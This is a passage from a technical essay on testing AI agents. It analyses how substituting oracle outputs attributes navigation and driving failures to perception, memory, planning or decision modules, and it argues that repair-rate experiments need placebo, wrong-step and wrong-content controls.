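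Rules that accepted a replacement after one or a few successful reruns did worse, with losses of 23 to 58 points. One of these rules, which is very close to CanTest's, chose the earliest replacement that succeeded in a single rerun. Liao and Liang measured where a correction helps most, which may differ from where the agent first went wrong. The earliest failure-inducing error is therefore a reasonable place to start an investigation, but fixing it may not help more than fixing a later one.

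### Replacing a whole module for a whole run

A tester can also replace one module for the entire run. This needs no list of errors and can correct a mistake that recurs at every step, but it doesn't show when the module went wrong. An agent with four capabilities needs only four reruns for each failure. These reruns would be a good next step for failures that replacing a single output can't fix.

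Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared two planners for a simulated robot arm that had to move a red block to a marked zone. One was Llama-3, an old language model, and the other was a script that knew the block's exact position and always produced a valid plan. Each planner had 75 attempts under matching conditions, most of them with a deliberately added fault:

| Added fault | Script succeeded | Llama-3 succeeded |
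|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delayed view of the scene | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Delayed view and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Targets moved out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Corrupted planner output | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 48 of 75 (64%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

Replacing Llama-3 with the script as planner raised the overall success rate by 20 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the attempts with corrupted output. In these, Joy damaged the text of Llama-3's plan, and the software rejected it. The script passes its plan on directly without writing any text, so the fault could not affect it. The difference therefore shows that the text format is fragile, not that Llama-3 plans badly.

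Without those attempts, each planner succeeded in 33 of its remaining 60, and the two had the same result in every matched pair. A correct plan did not prevent any of the 27 failures, so the planner did not cause them. A developer should work on the arm's grip and movement rather than the planner.

However, the experiment could hardly have detected a weakness in planning. The delayed view was wrong by only 2.5 centimetres, which was within the gripper's tolerance. When the targets were out of reach, no planner could have succeeded. Whether the grip slipped depended on random numbers that both planners shared. The task was so simple that Llama-3 completed all ten attempts without a fault. On a harder task, the same comparison could show whether planning was limiting the robot.

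The example also shows that the replacement should receive its input and pass on its output in the same way as the original module. Otherwise, the system may succeed because the replacement avoids a fault elsewhere.

### Using the blame to generate more tests

CanTest also uses attribution to decide what to test next. After each failure, it takes the size of the blamed error and multiplies it by a weight:

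weight for capability C = average number of failures per capability / number of failures blamed on C

If perception already accounts for twice the average number of failures, its weight is 0.5, which shifts the search toward other capabilities. CanTest is more likely to base new instructions on those with high scores. It usually makes small changes to high-scoring instructions, such as choosing a different object in the same room. For low-scoring instructions, it usually changes the destination room.

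With CanTest, Chen and colleagues found between 23% and 34% more failures than with VLATest, the best of the three methods they compared it with. VLATest was designed for robot arms, and they had to adapt it to navigation. They also sorted by hand 100 ApexNav failures from each method. CanTest's failures covered all eight types in their classification, while VLATest's covered six, with no cases of walking in circles or remembering events in the wrong order.

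These results show that attribution helps find failures, even if it sometimes identifies the wrong capability. A search can benefit from a rough signal because every new test still has to produce a real failure. But attribution has to be correct if a developer uses it to decide which module to repair.

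## What a high repair rate does and does not prove

CanTest uses substitution to attribute a failed run to a capability. Chen and colleagues also use substitution as evidence that their oracles are accurate. They took the failures CanTest had found, replaced the outputs of the capability identified in each with the oracle's expected outputs, and counted how many runs then succeeded.

### Results for three agents and four capabilities

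Repair rates ranged from 81.30% for ApexNav's memory failures to 96.69% for Mem2Ego's decision failures. The table's last row and last column are sums of the published counts.

| Blamed capability | ApexNav | MGDM | Mem2Ego | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60.9 of 72.2 (84.35%) | 62.4 of 74.7 (83.53%) | 52.7 of 61.4 (85.83%) | 176.0 of 208.3 (84.5%) |
| Memory | 53.9 of 66.3 (81.30%) | 46.2 of 56.1 (82.35%) | 35.8 of 42.8 (83.64%) | 135.9 of 165.2 (82.3%) |
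| Planning | 45.7 of 52.5 (87.05%) | 42.6 of 49.3 (86.41%) | 59.3 of 66.1 (89.71%) | 147.6 of 167.9 (87.9%) |
| Decision | 56.6 of 59.5 (95.13%) | 61.4 of 64.7 (94.90%) | 61.3 of 63.4 (96.69%) | 179.3 of 187.6 (95.6%) |
| All capabilities | 217.1 of 250.5 (86.7%) | 212.6 of 244.8 (86.8%) | 209.1 of 233.7 (89.5%) | 638.8 of 729.0 (87.6%) |

The counts are fractional, apparently because they are averages over repeated experiments. Chen and colleagues do not report how many repetitions they ran or how much the rates varied between them.

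They reason that if the oracles are accurate, replacing an output with the expected one should easily repair the run. Because every repair rate was above 80%, they conclude that the expected outputs are "reliable and accurate".

They also suggest why decision failures were the easiest to repair. Perception, memory and planning come earlier in the chain, so their errors can impair later decisions. Suppose each later capability handles a corrected output properly 95% of the time. The repair rate would then be 100% for decisions, which depend on no later capability, 95% for plans, which depend on one, 90% for memory, which depends on two, and 86% for perception, which depends on three.

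The real rates roughly follow this pattern, except that memory, not perception, has the lowest rate for all three agents. The gap is only about two percentage points, but something besides position in the chain may make memory harder to repair, such as the form in which an agent stores its past.

An accurate oracle would probably produce a high repair rate. It does not follow that a high repair rate requires an accurate oracle. That conclusion needs four further assumptions:

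- The oracle could have done badly on these failures, because nobody had selected them for being repairable.
- The runs succeeded because of the replacement and not by chance.
- Only a correct output can rescue a failed run.
- The outputs that Chen and colleagues replaced are typical of everything the oracle judges.

### Failures that a replacement had already repaired

CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if replacing that error has already made the run succeed. All 729 failures in the table are attributed to a capability, so a replacement should have repaired each of them before the experiment began. If the experiment repeats the same replacements and the simulator behaves the same way, the repair rate will be 100% regardless of the oracle's quality.

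Suppose an agent fails 1,000 runs, and substituting an oracle's outputs would fix 800 of them if the oracle is good but only 100 if it is poor. CanTest would attribute those 800 or 100 failures. If the tester then repeats the replacements on only the attributed failures, both oracles score 100%. The share of all failed runs that a replacement fixed, 80% or 10%, distinguishes the good oracle from the poor one, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

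The search for new test cases adds another bias because it concentrates on situations where the oracle reported a large deviation and its correction worked. Chen and colleagues also attributed about 228 failures from randomly generated instructions, which avoid this bias, but they report repair rates only for the failures that CanTest generated.

Yet between 3% and 19% of the failures were not repaired, depending on the agent and capability, for a total of 90.2 out of 729. Chen and colleagues do not explain why a replacement that had worked once would fail the second time, but there are at least three possible reasons.

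A high repair rate can include reruns that succeeded by chance. Suppose there are 140 failed runs. In 100 of them, the replacement corrects the real fault, and a rerun then succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 40, the replacement makes no difference, but the agent still succeeds on 30% of reruns. The first round of reruns produces 95 + 12 = 107 successes, so CanTest attributes 107 failures. The second round repairs about 94 of these, or 88%, almost the same as the real rate. Twelve of the 107 attributions would be wrong, and only a placebo rerun, with the agent's own output, could reveal this.

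The results for individual agents suggest that chance does not fully explain the missing repairs. Song, Chen and colleagues describe MGDM as calling GPT-4 at the start of each sub-task and periodically during the run, so its behaviour can easily vary. ApexNav uses its language model only before the run starts, according to Zhang, Du and colleagues. If varying answers from language models caused the missing repairs, MGDM should have a lower repair rate than ApexNav, but the two rates are almost identical. Other kinds of random variation could still affect both agents.

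Attribution replaces one output at one step. Chen and colleagues describe the repair experiment only as "replacing the outputs of the erroneous capabilities" and don't mention a step. They may have replaced the blamed capability's output at every step from the error onwards, or corrected several capabilities together.

Replacing outputs over more steps usually helps the agent more, but it also inserts more of the oracle's mistakes. If RAM recognises the green door at step 12 but misses it at steps 13 to 20, replacing only the output at step 12 might repair the run, while replacing the outputs at all nine steps might not.

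The planning results make more sense if the replacements lasted for many steps. In CanTest's formulas, the agent makes a new plan at every step, so a route inserted at one step would determine only one action before the agent's own planner took over again. With ApexNav's usual settings, that action is a move of 25 centimetres or a turn of 30 degrees. One such action is unlikely to have repaired 88% of the runs.

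The published rule lets CanTest attribute a failure to a capability only when a replacement has worked. The software might still attribute one when no replacement has worked, for example by falling back on the earliest error. That would explain why Chen and colleagues' results include no unattributed failures.

This explanation would largely remove the selection problem. Then 87.6% would be close to the share of all failures that a replacement can repair, which is the figure a tester wants. But the remaining 12.4% of failures would have no failure-inducing error by Chen and colleagues' definition, even though they would still count as failures of perception, memory, planning or decision.

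It also fits their account of the lower rates for perception, memory and planning. If a corrected output had already passed through the later capabilities successfully, the length of the chain could not explain why it failed the next time. Anyone relying on the repair rate should check CanTest's released code to see which procedure produced it.

### Wrong blame can survive a successful repair

Even without selection, a repaired run would not prove that the agent's original output was wrong. Many failures have more than one workable repair, so *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging teams of language-model agents, tests several possible explanations of a failure. It turns each explanation into a change, replays the run with that change, and compares the result with the original.

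Automatic program repair has a similar problem, called overfitting, in which a patch can pass all the available tests and still be wrong. *Poracle* (Ismayilzada, Ur Rahman et al., 2023) therefore tests patches under preservation conditions, which describe when the repaired program should behave exactly as it did before. A repaired navigation run has passed only one test, so it is weak evidence that the inserted output was correct.

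The planning oracle is the most exposed to this objection, because it uses the full map. In this invented example, an agent may take up to 100 steps:

1. At step 60, it reaches a hallway with two unexplored rooms. It plans to look in the nearer one first, which is sensible but costs 10 extra steps.
2. Later, it forgets where it has been and walks in a circle for 12 steps.
3. The direct route from the hallway takes 25 steps, so the whole run would take 60 + 10 + 12 + 25 = 107 steps, and it fails.

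When CanTest inserts the pathfinder's route at step 60, the agent skips the unnecessary room. It still walks in the circle, but arrives after 97 steps. The run counts as repaired, and the failure is attributed to planning because the agent originally searched the room before walking in the circle. But the agent's plan was reasonable, and its only real fault was in its memory.

The repair rate also does not measure how well the oracle compares outputs. Suppose a tester sets the planning threshold to zero, so that every route except the pathfinder's own counts as an error. The oracle then rejects many good plans, but it inserts the same routes as before, and these can repair the same runs. The extra false alarms may even increase the number of repaired runs, because CanTest has more steps at which to try a replacement.

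A route from the full map can also make up for a limit in the agent's design. ApexNav builds a single flat map and has no strategy for changing floors. On two of the three building collections that Zhang, Du and colleagues used, more than 13% of runs failed because the target was on a different floor. A pathfinder that led ApexNav up the stairs might repair such a run. The failure would then be classed as a planning error, even though ApexNav could not have made the right plan because it cannot map the upper floor.

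Missing labels in the simulator can have the same effect. If an agent finds the right chair but fails because that chair has no label, using a pathfinder to lead it to a labelled chair counts as a repair, even though the original output was already right.

A successful memory repair may depend on a false record. If CanTest takes the expected memory from the expert's route instead of the agent's own path, the agent receives descriptions of a living room and a green door it has never seen. These descriptions could lead it back to the right place, and a high repair rate would then be evidence for the wrong version of the memory oracle.

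Perception is less exposed, because RAM works only from the agent's own images. A wrong label can still help by luck. For example, RAM might label a window as a door, and the agent might turn towards it and notice the real door nearby.

The decision oracle inserts an action from the agent's own plan, so a repair shows only that the plan was good enough to follow. The 95.6% repair rate therefore mainly reflects how good the agents' plans were.

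### Errors and runs outside the experiment

CanTest replaces only outputs the oracle rejected, so errors the oracle misses cannot directly lower the repair rate. In the earlier example of 200 labelled steps, the perception oracle caught 16 of 20 errors. If it had caught only five, and all five were repairable, the repair rate could still have been 100%.

False alarms in successful runs can't lower the rate either, because those runs need no repair. An oracle that reported 30 errors in every successful run would be of little use to a developer, but its repair rate could be just as high. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm applies the oracles to every run before checking whether it failed, then gives each successful run a score of zero. They may therefore already have the data to estimate false alarms. People would have to inspect a sample of the reported errors, since some would be real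 mistakes that the agent recovered from.

The experiment also reveals little about failures with several causes. If CanTest leaves out failures that no single replacement can repair, they do not affect the rate. If it includes them, they lower the rate even when every expected output is correct.

*DoVer* partly addresses this problem by measuring progress as well as success. For example, a replacement might bring a lost agent back to the living room, but a second error might then stop it from going through the green door. A progress score would record the improvement, whereas CanTest's repair rate counts the replacement as a failure.

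### What the result does rule out

The repair rate is still evidence against serious mistakes in the expected outputs. A pathfinder that led agents to the wrong rooms, or a program that attached labels to the wrong images, would repair very few runs. This is true even if CanTest selected the failures for being repairable, because with an oracle that faulty it would have found few failures to attribute.

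To see how much more the rate can show, let r be the repair rate, a the share of inserted outputs that are correct, and w the chance that an incorrect output rescues a run anyway. If a correct output always rescues the run, then

r = a + (1 − a)w, so a = (r − w)/(1 − w)

With a repair rate of 87.6%, the result depends heavily on w:

| Chance that an incorrect output rescues the run | Share of inserted outputs that are correct |
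|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 38% |

These shares are minimums. If correct outputs sometimes fail to rescue a run, a larger share of outputs must be correct to reach the same repair rate. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the failures for being repairable. Chen and colleagues did not measure w, which is probably low for a list of wrong object labels and higher for a poor route that still leads to the target.

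Even a high value of *a* would show only that the inserted outputs were good, not that the outputs they replaced were bad. This matters most for planning. Few people would doubt that a program with a complete map can find a route. It is harder to tell whether the agent's own route deserved to be rejected, and the repair rate does not show this.

### Immediate braking as the correct answer

*MoDitector* includes a similar experiment with a simulated self-driving system. The experiment covered four situations: merging onto a highway, taking an exit ramp, and turning left or right at a junction without traffic signals. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

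Wang and colleagues reran every collision that MoDitector had attributed to a single module. They replaced that module's outputs for the rest of the run, starting at its first error in the last half second before the collision. The scope of the replacement is therefore much clearer than in CanTest.

| Module | Replacement | Collisions | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Object boxes from the simulator | 55.3 | 49.3 | 89.2% |
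| Prediction | The paths that other vehicles actually took | 75.3 | 67.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | Immediate braking | 71.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | Immediate braking | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100% |

This experiment avoids the main selection problem. *MoDitector* attributes a collision to a module if only that module erred in the last half second, without first testing whether replacing it prevents the collision. Replacement could therefore have failed for any of these collisions, and it did fail for about 11% of those attributed to perception or prediction.

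A milder form of selection remains, because collisions with only one faulty module are probably easier to repair than others, since the rest of the system was working within its tolerances. The repair rates may not apply to the many other collisions.

The replacements for perception and prediction come from reliable sources. The simulator provides each object's exact position, and the other vehicles follow waypoints set in advance, so their recorded paths should stay accurate even when the tested car behaves differently in the rerun. The two repair rates of about 89% are the most convincing in either study.

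However, the rerun in the prediction experiment used each vehicle's true path, without the shift that the oracle's expected output includes to allow for perception errors. It shows that accurate predictions prevent most of these collisions, but it does not directly test the paths the oracle uses for comparison.

The perfect scores for planning and control are much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues used braking because there are too many possible routes and commands to single out one as correct, but braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused it. If MoDitector wrongly attributed a collision to planning when it began with a perception error, braking might well prevent the collision and make that attribution appear correct.

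Speed may matter more than the cause of the mistake. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a constant v metres per second. Half a second before the collision, it is v/2 metres away. If it then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it stops in time if v is below 8 metres per second (about 29 kilometres per hour), regardless of which module made the mistake.

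A useful comparison would be to also brake in the collisions blamed on perception and prediction. If braking prevented all of them too, the 100% rates would be no evidence that MoDitector had identified the right module.

Wang and colleagues, much like Chen and colleagues, say the repair rates for perception and prediction are lower because a correct output early in the chain does not guarantee safe decisions later. This is plausible, but the rates may also be lower because only the planning and control reruns used emergency braking.

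Like CanTest's experiment, this one includes no safe runs, so it cannot measure false alarms in them, and it does not count the errors that the oracles missed. Wang and colleagues ran the simulator in a synchronised mode to reduce random variation, but do not report how many collisions would have disappeared in a rerun with the original outputs.

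## Controls that a repair experiment needs

CanTest's repair rate of 87.6% would mean more if Chen and colleagues had also measured how often the same runs succeed with no repair, or with a wrong one. A tester can plan these comparisons from the start:

1. Choose failed runs by a rule that does not depend on whether the oracle can repair them.
2. Restore each run to the chosen step and check the restoration.
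3. Substitute the oracle's expected output.
4. Let the agent continue, and repeat this several times.
5. Repeat the reruns with control outputs in place of the expected one.
6. Report every run, including those that nothing repaired.

### Choosing the failures

The tester should collect failures from ordinary or randomly generated instructions and keep all of them, or a random sample. The tester also has to set a rule in advance for where to substitute, such as at the earliest error the oracle reports. CanTest's rule needs reruns to find the error to blame, so a tester who prefers it can use one set of reruns to choose the error and a fresh set to measure the repair rate.

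A failed run in which the oracle reports no error still counts in the total as unrepaired, so missed errors lower the repair rate.

Some failures are poor test material because they happen by chance. *Before the Fall* examined 25 failed runs by agents that use tools, and compared the chance of failure from points within each run with the chance from the start. Seven runs were unstable. In five others, the agent was already likely to fail from the start, so no later step could be singled out. Only the remaining 13 had a point at which the chance of failure clearly rose.

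Canale and Soulis screened the failures in ReplayRCA, their benchmark of simulated back-office work. An agent first had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts, which left 78 failures. They then restarted each run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Each time, the agent repeated that action and continued. They kept a failure only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. Across the 62 remaining failures, an average of 3.5% of continuations succeeded.

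This screening depends only on the agent, so it doesn't favour any oracle, but it does limit what the results apply to. Canale and Soulis also excluded runs that reached the step limit, because one correction cannot fix inefficiency. A tester of navigation agents should not copy that exclusion, since walking in circles until the steps run out is one of the failures that most need explaining.

Stable failures also become rarer as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced three repeated failures, and none of them passed the second stage. A tester with a good agent may have to accept unstable failures and use more reruns.

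The control should use fresh reruns rather than the ones used for screening. A run that succeeds 30% of the time without any repair still has a 53% chance of passing the second stage, and the screening reruns will understate the success rate of the runs that pass.

### Restoring the run

To substitute an output at step 12, the tester has to recreate the full state just before that step. For a navigation agent, this includes the robot's position and direction, the number of steps used, the map it has built and the contents of its memory. The tester can save a snapshot of this state during the run, or start again and repeat the recorded actions up to step 12. Canale and Soulis repeat the actions, and their software checks that every response from the environment matches the record byte for byte.

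A snapshot can look perfect and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of an environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored 24 saved states and compared what happened next with the original, live run:

| Share of tool calls that fail | Snapshot alone: states that diverged | Snapshot and random-stream position: states that diverged |
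|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 20% | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The cause was the random number generator. A starting number, called the seed, fixes a stream of random numbers, and the environment takes the next one whenever it decides whether a tool call fails. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of the stream. The restored copy had the right seed but began at the start of the stream, so a call that worked in the live run could fail in the copy. Saving the position in the stream with the snapshot removed every difference.

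Two common checks would have missed the problem. The snapshots had identical hashes (short codes that change if any of the saved data changes), but the saved data did not include the position. Five copies of each state also matched one another in all 24 cases, because they all started from the same wrong place. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the recorded actions, exposed the fault.

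The script retried failed calls up to ten times and reached the same final result in every state, so a tester who compared only final results would have concluded that the restoration was perfect. An agent might respond to a failed call by trying something else, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test an agent, so the effect on a repair rate is unknown.

They found another fault in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. At first, restoring its database files had no effect because the program kept using copies in memory. The program gave no error message.

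A faulty restoration does not spoil the comparison between the repaired run and its control if both start from the same restored copy. But both may differ from the run that the tester wanted to explain, which weakens the link to the original failure. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, random replay errors mainly added noise, which averaging over more reruns can reduce. Averaging generally cannot remove an error that shifts all the results in the same direction.

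An agent may not fail again in the same way, even after an exact restoration. *Repair or Resample?* tested this with SymTrace, software that restarts a team of language-model agents and feeds them their recorded responses up to a chosen step. The recorded part matched exactly in every replay, but the original failure recurred in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of runs in which the agents started again from the beginning. In one case, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had accepted the first time.

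Fixing the seed may not make replies repeatable either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a language model run by an outside company, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls produced matching replies. A tester who relies on an outside model therefore has to estimate success rates from multiple runs.

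### Substituting and repeating

Before the reruns start, the tester decides whether to replace only one step's output or every output from that step onwards, and keeps to that choice in all the controls.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that the replaced error caused the failure. Suppose an agent would succeed in 10% of reruns without repair, and the oracles report 20 errors in each failed run. If the tester does one rerun per error, replacing only that error, and the reruns are independent, at least one rerun will succeed in 88% of the failed runs even if no replacement has any effect. Under CanTest's rule, the tester would conclude that each of those runs had a failure-inducing error.

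Five reruns of each replacement help only if the tester requires more than one success:

| Chance of success without a repair | At least one success in five | At least three successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |

When a retry avoids a failure, *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for training self-driving systems, runs it a second time with fresh randomness to check that it succeeds again.

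Sharing random numbers between a repaired run and its control makes the comparison more precise. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), both versions of a run start from one snapshot and share later random draws, so less of the difference between them is due to luck. For a robot, the same slip of the gripper could happen in both. The numbers must still change from one pair of reruns to the next, because otherwise five reruns may repeat the same result.

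### The placebo rerun

In a placebo rerun, the tester restores the run to the same step and reinserts the agent's original output in the same way as the oracle's. If the oracle's labels must be translated into MGDM's numerical memory, the tester should translate the agent's labels the same way. The placebo result then includes any effects of the translation, the restart and chance.

ReplayRCA builds this comparison into its score. A language model reads the record of a failed run, chooses a step t, and proposes one replacement action a′ for the agent's original action a_t. The score is

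ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Y_j is 1 if the agent completes the task in continuation j and 0 otherwise. Canale and Soulis use k = 5, so each score compares five continuations after the replacement with five after the original action.

In one run, an agent had to pay a customer for late deliveries and confirm this by email, but the email was missing or incomplete. At step 43, seven of the 13 models tested proposed a better email, which succeeded in all five continuations. With the agent's own email, one in five continuations succeeded, so the score was 100 − 20 = 80 points.

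Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so the replacement scored −60 points. Its plain repair rate would be 0%, which would make it look useless when it probably did harm.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Continuations succeeded 55.8% of the time with its replacements and 4.5% of the time with the matching placebos. The other models scored between 32.3 and 48.4 points, and none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. These scores are not a target for CanTest, because the models had to find the mistake and invent a correction, whereas CanTest already has a stored expected output.

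The placebo has to be at the same step as the replacement. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Many of these steps probably came before the mistake, so the agent had another chance to avoid it. Subtracting that figure from Grok 4.7's success rate would have reduced its score from 51.3 to 28.1 points.

A tester can't use a placebo rate from another study either. In *Repair or Resample?*, unguided reruns from the beginning repaired only 6.90% of 536 failures, with up to three attempts per failure. Those failures came from long, difficult web tasks, and easier tasks might have a much higher rate.

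Successful runs were far less stable. When the researchers reran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even though the model's temperature was set to zero. One run counted as an accidental repair had not fixed the underlying problem. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never obtained the weather records, but on a rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge of the climate. Reading a sample of the repaired runs would catch such cases.

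The overall success rate can also hide how unstable the results are. If a rerun without any change turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the rate stays the same even though 20 results changed. *AskALCF* (2026), which tests an assistant for supercomputer users, therefore counts an effect only if it exceeds both the change in the rate and the number of individual changes in an unmodified control.

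### Wrong steps

A placebo rerun shows whether the inserted output made a difference, but not whether the step mattered, because useful information might have helped at almost any point. To test that, a wrong-step control inserts the oracle's output for some other step of the same run.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks a suspicious step in an agent's run, tests a correction there by replay, and uses the result to improve its diagnosis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT's placebo and wrong-step controls ran at a temperature of 0.2, while the repaired runs used 0. A difference in success could come partly from this difference in temperature. Controls should copy every setting of the repaired run except the one under test.

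*Repair or Resample?* compared making a single correction at three different places in a failed run. Correcting a step with visible symptoms of a fault repaired 20.15% of failures, compared with 3.73% for a random step and 1.31% for the last step. But only the corrections at steps with symptoms came with a description of those symptoms, so better instructions may explain part of the advantage. To isolate the effect of which step is corrected, a tester has to give the same kind of help at each one.

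*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) made the places chosen for repair more comparable. A language model rewrote either the code that tests had identified as faulty or a randomly chosen piece. In the larger comparison, 4.3% of repairs at the suspected fault succeeded, against 1.1% at a random place. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was probably real, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.2. Finding the fault therefore had some value, but a completely fresh attempt did better than the targeted repair.

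Choosing a step too close to the original makes the control uninformative. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings to agents whose tools had failed without an error message. Two models each attempted 57 tasks:

| Warning | First model completed | Second model completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 |
| At the faulty result | 16 | 17 |
| At the next suitable result | 17 | 15 |

On average, a warning at the faulty result did only 0.88 percentage points better than a delayed one, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14. Apparently, either the exact timing mattered little or the delayed warning still came early enough to help. An agent that learns about the green door at step 13 may likewise do as well as one that learns at step 12. A control that supplies the oracle's output at the wrong step should therefore use a step far enough away that the output no longer applies to the agent's current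 problem.

### Wrong capabilities and wrong contents

A wrong-capability control makes a correction at the same step but to a different capability. If the oracle attributes a failure to perception, the tester might leave the agent's labels alone and insert the expected plan. This checks the attribution more directly than a placebo does, because if the attribution is right, the failure should be harder to repair by correcting the plan than by correcting the labels.

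If the other capability's output already matched the expected one, inserting the expected output changes nothing and the control is another placebo. If its output also deviated, the control is a real alternative, but it may succeed by correcting the consequences of the original error. The tester should report which kind of control each run had.

Correcting a different module sometimes works better than correcting the weakest one. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) examined agents made of four language-model modules. It identified the module that limited performance most, then supplied five corrections to one module at a time. With two of the agents, correcting the identified module made performance worse. Correcting another module gave the best results, although the gain over no corrections was not statistically reliable. The method changed the modules' instructions rather than replacing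 single outputs, but it shows that identifying the weakest module is not enough to determine which one to change.

A wrong-content control keeps both the step and the capability, and inserts an output that looks plausible but is incorrect. It measures how often any change at that point would rescue the run. For CanTest, a tester could use the following:

| Capability | Plausible but incorrect output |
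|---|---|
| Perception | The expected labels, with the green door changed to a window |
| Memory | An accurate record of a different run of similar length |
| Planning | A valid route of similar length to the wrong room |
| Decision | An action that is neither the planned one nor the one the agent chose |

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that edits a control policy, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. The model normally receives a report of the errors in each region. As a control, the researchers kept the report's format but shuffled the errors between regions. On one pooled measure, the results with the shuffled report looked close to those with the true one, so a tester could not have used that measure alone to tell whether the report's contents mattered.

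An experiment inside a language model shows what a useful set of controls looks like. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), researchers replaced part of the model's internal state at the start of an answer that would otherwise have been false:

| Replacement | False answers corrected |
|---|---|
| State from a correct answer to the same question | 8 of 24 (33.3%) |
| State from a correct answer to a different question | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
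| State from another false answer to the same question | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| None | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |

Only the matching correct state did clearly better than leaving the model alone, which suggests that the state's content mattered, not just the disturbance. The numbers are small, though, and the difference between the matching state and a correct answer to another question narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

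Planning needs one more control because the expected route is computed from the full map, while the agent may have seen only part of the building. The tester can also insert the best route that a planner could compute from the parts the agent has seen. If the full-map route repairs 50 runs and the limited route repairs 20, the other 30 repairs are mainly due to the extra map information, so they are not good evidence that the agent planned badly.

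### Substituting in successful runs

A repair experiment that uses only failed runs cannot show whether the oracle's outputs harm runs that were going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* found that interventions can disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Intervening lowered performance by up to 26 percentage points on tasks with a high success rate, but raised it by 2.8 points on ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agents often failed.

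The tester should therefore also take successful runs in which the oracle reported an error and insert the expected output at that point. If the agent then fails more often than after a placebo, the expected output is wrong or the agent cannot use it. The placebo is needed here too, because more than half the reruns of successful runs in *Repair or Resample?* failed without any intervention. If the agent succeeds as often as after the placebo, the expected output is at least harmless, but the original output may also have been fine.

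### An experiment with 60 failures

In an invented example, a tester collects 60 failures of a navigation agent, each from a different randomly generated instruction. The oracles report at least one error in every run, and the tester makes substitutions at the earliest one. The tester reruns each failure five times with the oracle's output for the blamed capability, five times with the oracle's output for another capability at the same step, and five times with the agent's own output, for a total of 900 reruns. A run counts as repaired under one of these conditions if at least three of the five reruns succeed.

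| Output inserted | Runs repaired | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's output, blamed capability | 50 of 60 | 83% | 72–91% |
| Oracle's output, another capability | 15 of 60 | 25% | 16–37% |
| Agent's own output (placebo) | 4 of 60 | 7% | 3–16% |

Since all three treatments use the same 60 runs, the tester can compare them run by run. The useful runs are those that one treatment repaired and the other did not:

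| Comparison | Only the first repaired | Only the second repaired | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed capability and placebo | 47 | 1 | 77 points | 65–88 |
| Blamed capability and another capability | 38 | 3 | 58 points | 44–73 |
| Another capability and placebo | 12 | 1 | 18 points | 8–29 |

The 77-point difference is strong evidence that the oracle's outputs repaired the runs, because restarting the agent and giving it another chance cannot explain the difference. If the placebo had repaired 45 runs, the oracle's 83% repair rate would have been very weak evidence.

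The 58-point difference supports the attribution, because correcting the blamed capability worked much more often than correcting another one. The 15 exceptions are still worth examining. If 11 of them came from inserting a full-map route after a perception error, the planning oracle can evidently fix runs that failed for other reasons, and the tester should be more cautious about failures blamed on planning.

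The 18-point difference means that a correct output can help even when it is supplied for the wrong capability. A method that named the wrong capability every time could still have a repair rate of around 25%, which is a stricter baseline for attribution than the placebo's 7%.

A wrong-content control would add an estimate of w, the chance that an incorrect output rescues a run anyway. Suppose plausible but incorrect outputs repair nine of the 60 runs, or 15%. The earlier formula for the share of inserted outputs that are correct then gives

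a = (0.833 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.80

If the incorrect outputs the tester made up are about as helpful as the oracle's real mistakes, at least about 80% of the oracle's outputs were correct.

The oracle's correction did not repair ten of the runs. The tester should examine each one and try correcting several steps or two capabilities together. Excluding these runs would raise the reported repair rate from 83% to 100%.

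None of the three differences shows that the outputs the oracle rejected were wrong. To find out, people have to judge a sample of them, using only what the agent could have known at the time.

### What to report

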